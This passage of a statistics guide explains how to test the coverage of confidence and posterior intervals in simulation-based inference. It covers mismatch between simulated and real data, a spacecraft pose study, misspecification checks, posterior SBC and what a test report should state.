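2. Draw new true values, new data and new random seeds.
3. Measure coverage separately in the interior, the edge bands, any gaps and the region outside the data, with enough cases in each.
4. Report interval width or an accuracy score as well, because a correction can reach the right coverage by discarding information.
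5. If the result leads to another change, simulate a new test set for the changed version.

When testing confidence intervals, every run has to repeat both the training and the correction. A scale factor estimated from one calibration set has its own error, and reusing it in all runs would leave that error out of the measured coverage. If the developers chose the correction while looking at one hand-written function, the retest should include other functions, because adding new noise to the same function can't show whether the correction works on others.

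## Whether a pass on simulated data carries over to real data

A model can pass every retest on fresh simulations and still give bad intervals for real data. We can rely on its intervals only if the model computes the right uncertainty for the simulated world and the simulated world resembles the real one. Coverage tests on simulated data are evidence only for the first condition.

Suppose a simulator adds normal noise with standard deviation 1, and a model trained on its data gives perfect 90% prediction intervals, which extend 1.645 on either side of the true function. If the real noise has standard deviation 1.5, these intervals contain only 2Φ(1.645/1.5) − 1 = 73% of real outcomes. Tests on simulated data would still show 90% coverage, and more simulations or a better network would not fix the problem, because the intervals are already correct for the simulator's noise.

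Like a biased model, a systematic mismatch between simulated and real data lowers coverage more as the amount of data grows. In the electricity example, real meters might read 1 kWh too low, an error the simulator leaves out. A 90% interval for a house's true average that allows only for the daily noise of 4 kWh would then contain that average 87% of the time with 3 days of readings, but less than 1% of the time with 300 days.

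Thiele points out that researchers can often trade one kind of failure for the other. More accurate simulators tend to be slower, so researchers have fewer simulations to train the network on. A crude, fast simulator may therefore give better coverage in simulated tests but worse coverage on real data.

With neural networks, a mismatch can also undermine the first claim. When the data are unlike anything the assumed model would produce, Markov chain Monte Carlo still targets that model's posterior, but *BayesFlow 2* explains that a trained network may drift away from it. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a model of human reaction times. The network and Markov chain Monte Carlo gave very similar posteriors on clean simulated data, but disagreed considerably when 10% of the reaction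 times were unusually fast or slow. A pass on simulated data therefore applies only to data that look like the simulations.

### A failure on real spacecraft images

*Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada, 2026) measures how much a model's coverage drops from synthetic images to real ones. A spacecraft approaching another needs an estimate of the other's pose (its position and orientation). The network, trained on synthetic images, locates 11 known points on the target and gives a confidence *p* for each.

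They used conformal prediction to turn these points into a set of possible poses. For each synthetic calibration image, they multiplied each point's error in pixels by its confidence *p* and kept the largest product. The threshold τ for a 90% set is roughly the 90th percentile of these largest products. In a new image, each point gets a disk of radius τ/*p*, and the set contains every pose that puts all 11 points inside their disks. The coverage guarantee doesn't apply to real images because they aren't exchangeable with synthetic ones.

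The real images were photographs of a spacecraft mock-up, 6,740 in diffuse light and 2,791 under a direct lamp. Some of the pose sets were empty, so the user could at least see that the method had failed. The last two columns count the sets that were not empty but excluded the true pose, which gave the user no warning.

| Nominal level | Coverage, diffuse light | Coverage, direct lamp | Failures without warning, diffuse light | Failures without warning, direct lamp |
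|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80.4% | 66.0% | 8.0% | 18.1% |
| 80% | 31.2% | 10.6% | 41.3% | 40.9% |
| 70% | 10.4% | 1.5% | 43.5% | 26.0% |

At the 95% level, coverage was 96.6% and 96.8%, so a test at that level alone would have missed the problem.

Chenni and colleagues then used image-translation networks to make the calibration images look like the real photographs. The translation leaves the pose unchanged, so the labels stay correct. With one of these networks, coverage at the 90% level rose to 93.6% in diffuse light and 92.9% under the lamp, and failures without a warning fell to 2.9% in both conditions. But the sets became much less precise. In two example images, the median disk radius grew from about 11 pixels to between 86 and 111. The translation networks had also learned from the test photographs, which Chenni and colleagues acknowledge is a favourable setting.

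They give a bound that explains when such a correction works:

real coverage ≥ nominal level − *d*,

where *d* is the total variation distance between the calibration scores and the real scores. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. With the original synthetic images, coverage under the lamp was 68.5 points too low at the 70% level, so *d* was at least 0.685. The translated images don't have to look real to a person, as long as the network makes similar errors on them. But measuring *d* requires real images with known poses, so the bound can't provide a guarantee in orbit.

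### Testing across several generating processes

A simulator can favour methods that share its assumptions. If the simulated noise is normal, a method that assumes normal noise has an advantage over one that must learn the shape of the noise from data. The advantage disappears, or reverses, if the real noise has a different shape.

van Breugel, Qian and van der Schaar (2023), in *Synthetic Data, Real Errors*, found a similar effect on measured accuracy. They trained generators with different numbers of layers on real prostate cancer records, then used the synthetic records to train and test a classifier. Tests on synthetic records greatly overstated its accuracy and strongly favoured the data from deeper generators. On real patients, the accuracy was about the same whichever generator had supplied the training data. They recommend testing each classifier on data from other, separately trained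 generators. This reduces the bias, though generators with the same design and the same training data may still share some errors.

For uncertainty, it helps to include processes that are wrong on purpose. The next table shows the effect on a model that knows the true function and assumes normal noise with standard deviation 1:

| Process that generates the outcomes | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals | Coverage of 99% intervals |
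|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| Normal noise with standard deviation 1.5 | 35% | 73% | 91% |
| Same standard deviation but heavier tails (a rescaled *t* distribution with 3 degrees of freedom) | 67% | 93% | 98% |
| One outcome in ten has five times the noise | 46% | 84% | 93% |
| All outcomes are higher by 1 | 33% | 74% | 94% |

With heavier tails, the 90% intervals look slightly too wide, but the 99% intervals miss twice as often as they should. This is another reason to test intervals at several levels.

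A test across processes could follow these steps:

1. Choose the processes before seeing any results, and include one that breaks each important assumption.
2. Train the model on one process and test it on all of them.
3. Increase each error gradually and record when coverage becomes unacceptable. In the noise example, 90% intervals fall to 85% coverage when the real noise is 14% larger than assumed, and to 80% when it is 28% larger.
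4. Report the results for each process separately.

The third step turns a general concern that the simulator is unrealistic into a specific question that an expert may be able to answer, such as whether the noise in the real data could be 14% larger than the simulator assumes.

Simulators from separate research teams are a good source of alternative processes. *The CAMELS-CROCODILE Simulation Suite* (2026) compares two simulators of galaxy formation that vary the same cosmological parameters. At their standard settings, the effects of gas and stars reduce small-scale matter clustering by up to about 27% in one simulator but only a few percent in the other. If a network is trained and tested on only one of them, a coverage test can't reveal this disagreement.

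In *Neural Simulation-based Inference with Hierarchical Priors for Detached Eclipsing Binaries*, Blaum Hough and Bloom (2026) train a network to infer the properties of pairs of stars. It was well calibrated on nearly 5,000 held-out simulations. All the simulated stars follow one set of stellar evolution models, with about 5% of leeway in size, temperature and brightness. Blaum Hough and Bloom warn that another set of models could shift several properties together, which this leeway may not cover. They leave a comparison between sets of models to future work.

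The tests can also get harder in stages. *Lens Modeling of STRIDES Strongly Lensed Quasars using Neural Posterior Estimation* (2024) starts with simulated lenses whose parameters deliberately differ from the training distribution, moves to a more complex simulated "doppelganger" set, and ends with images from the Hubble Space Telescope. If the network fails at one stage, the features added at that stage are the likely cause.

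### Checks that use the real data

Several checks compare the real data with the simulator or test the model on data similar to the real data. The table shows the results they would give in the electricity example if the real noise were 6 kWh instead of 4, if the meters read 1 kWh too low, or if the posterior computation were wrong for data like the observed readings.

| Check | Noise too large | Meters too low | Wrong computation |
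|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rank test | No | No | Only if the failure is common and doesn't cancel |
| Comparing real and simulated summaries | If the summaries include the spread | Only with many houses | No |
| Posterior predictive check | With enough days | No | Sometimes |
| Posterior SBC | No | No | Usually |
| Real cases with known truth | Yes | Yes | If such cases are included |

Schmitt and colleagues train a network to reduce each dataset to a few summary numbers, and make the summaries of simulated data follow a standard normal distribution. They then measure how far the summaries of real data differ from those of simulated data. They set the threshold for flagging a mismatch by repeating the comparison with simulated data in place of the real data.

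The choice of summaries determines what this check can detect. In one experiment, the task was to infer two averages from 100 observations. With two summaries, the check detected a wrong prior but not a wrong noise level. With four, it detected both, but the posterior estimates were less accurate when the noise level was wrong.

The first result makes sense because two sample averages are enough to infer two true averages. But they contain very little information about the noise. If the prior and the assumed noise both have standard deviation 1 and the real noise has 1.5, the standard deviation of a sample average across datasets rises only from 1.005 to 1.011, which would be nearly impossible to notice. Yet the 90% posterior intervals would cover only 73% of true values. Summaries that are sufficient for estimating the parameters may therefore not show that the simulator is wrong.

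Schmitt and colleagues warn that the check has low power when there are very few real datasets, although five were enough in their COVID-19 example. In the electricity example, detecting meters that read 1 kWh too low would take three-day averages from about 200 houses, and even then the readings might be low because the houses really use less.

**Observations outside the simulated range.** The same comparison can flag a single observation that lies far from all the simulations. This helps catch a broken sensor or a new kind of object, but it misses moderate errors. In the noise example, an alarm for outcomes more than 3 units from the true function would flag 0.3% of simulated outcomes and only 4.6% of real ones. A check on inputs alone can miss even large errors. If a house gets a new heating system, winter temperatures stay in their usual range, but the relation between temperature and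 electricity use changes.

**Posterior predictive checks** draw parameters from the posterior for the real data, simulate new data from them, and test whether the real data look typical of the simulations. In the electricity example, comparing the spread of the readings would reveal noise of 6 kWh instead of 4 after about 20 days. Comparing the average reading would not, because the posterior has already adapted to that average. In *Posterior SBC*, Säilynoja and colleagues explain that using the same data for the fit and the check can make the check too lenient. Schmitt and colleagues add that the check depends on the posterior being accurate, so it measures simulator error only indirectly.

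A posterior predictive check can't detect the faulty meters, because the posterior shifts down with the readings and the new simulated readings match them. One remedy is to include the simulator's error as another unknown. *An Introduction to the Calibration of Computer Models* (2023) describes this approach and warns that the data often can't separate the error from the parameters. The readings here show only the sum of the house's true average and the meter's error. If the prior for the meter's error has a standard deviation of 1 kWh, the uncertainty about the true average never falls much below 1 kWh, even with many days of data. The resulting interval is wider than one that ignores the meter's error, but it represents the uncertainty more accurately.

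**Calibration centred on the observed dataset.** Säilynoja and colleagues' posterior SBC applies the rank test to datasets close to the real one:

1. Compute the posterior for the real data and draw one parameter value from it.
2. Simulate a new dataset from that value.
3. Compute the posterior given the real and simulated data together.
4. Rank the value from step 1 among draws from this second posterior.
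5. Repeat and check whether the ranks are uniform.

In the electricity example, the real readings of 51, 53 and 58 gave a posterior centred on 53 with standard deviation 2. Suppose a draw from this posterior is 54, and three readings simulated from that draw are 49, 55 and 58. The posterior from all six readings is centred on 53.4 with standard deviation 1.5, so about 65% of its draws are below 54. If the computation is right, the ranks of such draws from the first posterior among draws from the second are uniform, because the first posterior acts as the prior for the second.

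Posterior SBC can disagree with the standard test in both directions. Säilynoja and colleagues fitted a model of 50 groups with five observations each, using two mathematically equivalent versions of the code. Both versions passed the standard test with 500 simulations, but one failed posterior SBC on a dataset with large differences between groups, and the other failed it on a dataset with small differences. For a predator-prey model, the standard test found a problem, but posterior SBC found none for the historical records of hare and lynx pelts. The parameter values that caused the problem were plausible under the prior but not given the data.

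They also tested neural posterior estimators for two models of human decision-making. Both estimators passed the standard test. On two real datasets, one estimator had a minor problem with one dataset, and the other was badly calibrated for one parameter on both.

However, posterior SBC generates its new data from the assumed model. If the real noise is 6 kWh and the model assumes 4 kWh, steps 2 and 3 both use 4 kWh, so the ranks are still uniform. A pass therefore strengthens the first claim where it matters most but gives little evidence for the second. Säilynoja and colleagues call a pass necessary but not sufficient for trusting the result.

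The most direct check is to measure coverage on real cases where the truth is known. For prediction intervals, ordinary held-out outcomes are enough. In the noise example, coverage of 73% would be four standard errors below the intended 90% after only 50 independent outcomes. Parameters are harder to check because learning their true values usually requires a controlled experiment or a separate measurement. *Inductive Domain Transfer In Misspecified Simulation-Based Inference* (Senouf, Wehenkel and colleagues, 2025) uses a wind tunnel whose hatch angle the experimenters set, and blood-pressure recordings from 350 patients for whom doctors had separately measured heart output. The heart-output measurements still contain errors, as their times may not exactly match those of the blood-pressure recordings.

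*MA-SBI* (2026) notes that such cases are typically unavailable in the settings that need simulation-based inference. Some methods therefore adapt to real data without any known parameters, but one that Senouf and colleagues tried failed completely when the mismatch was large. The spacecraft correction probably worked because changing an image's appearance doesn't change the pose. Many scientific problems have no similar property to rely on.

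### Why a simulated failure is strong evidence

A failure on simulated data can be more informative than a pass. If the data come from exactly the prior and noise that the model assumes, and there are enough runs to rule out chance, bad coverage can't be due to an unrealistic simulator and must come from a fault in the code, the computation or the training. The overconfident posteriors that Hermans and colleagues found are failures of this kind. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* argues that overconfidence is worse for science than too much caution, because it can lead researchers to reject a correct theory, whereas too much caution can only stop them from rejecting a wrong one.

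The simulator's assumptions have to match the model's, though. As explained earlier, a Bayesian model can miss its nominal coverage on one hand-written function even if it has no fault. A faulty model can also do well on real data. Intervals that are 50% too wide for the simulated noise cover 98.6% of simulated outcomes, but they would cover 90% of real outcomes if the real noise had standard deviation 1.5 rather than 1. That would be luck, and a tester who suspected larger noise could simulate it instead.

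Simulated tests also help to explain failures elsewhere. In *Lens Model Accuracy in the Expected LSST Lensed AGN Sample* (2025), a network that models gravitational lenses was underconfident on simulated lenses from a shifted and narrower distribution than the training set. A second test, with lenses from the training distribution, indicated that most of the underconfidence came from the shift. Some bias remained for two parameters, so the shift could not explain everything. (As with trimmed test cases, a narrower test set can make even a correct posterior look underconfident.)

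### What a test report should state

A coverage figure means little without the conditions behind it. A report should give at least the following:

- The process that generated the data, including the function or prior, the noise, the inputs and any settings that the model also received. It should say whether training and test data came from the same simulator.
- The yardstick, which may be new outcomes, the true function, the true parameters or a reference posterior, along with every nominal level tested.
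- The grouping, meaning which cases each coverage figure averages over, and whether the testers chose the groups before seeing the results.
- The number of independent runs, with standard errors. It should say whether each run retrained the model and how many runs failed.
- Any regions excluded from the test, with the reason and the share of cases removed.

Jarugula, Nord and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Lensing Cosmology with Population-level Calibrated Neural Ratio Estimation*, give much of this information. They use ten test sets. One covers a large region of two cosmological parameters, and the other nine cover smaller regions inside it. Each set has 100 pairs of parameter values and 100 simulated lenses per pair. They also say they kept the test ranges well inside the training ranges to avoid edge effects, so readers know not to apply the results near the edges.

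A report of the test should say whether the result supports a claim about simulated data or about real data. *Neural Posterior Estimation for Tomographic Weak Lensing Mass Mapping* (2026) reports coverage close to nominal, but explains that the training and test images came from the same simulator, so the test did not address a shift to real images. *Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) uses a language model to write candidate simulators. It says that its rank test certifies the inference network only when training and test data share a simulator, and it doesn't claim that the test certifies candidate simulators that may be wrong.

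For the electricity model, a short report with invented results might read: "We tested 90% confidence intervals for average daily use against the true function. We drew 1,000 functions from the model's own prior, added normal noise of 4 kWh and retrained the model each time. Coverage was 90% at 0 °C and 84% at −14 °C, with standard errors of about 1 point. We chose both temperatures in advance and did not test below −15 °C. When we raised the simulated noise to 6 kWh but the model still assumed 4 kWh, coverage at 0 °C fell to 74%. We have not checked the noise level in real houses."
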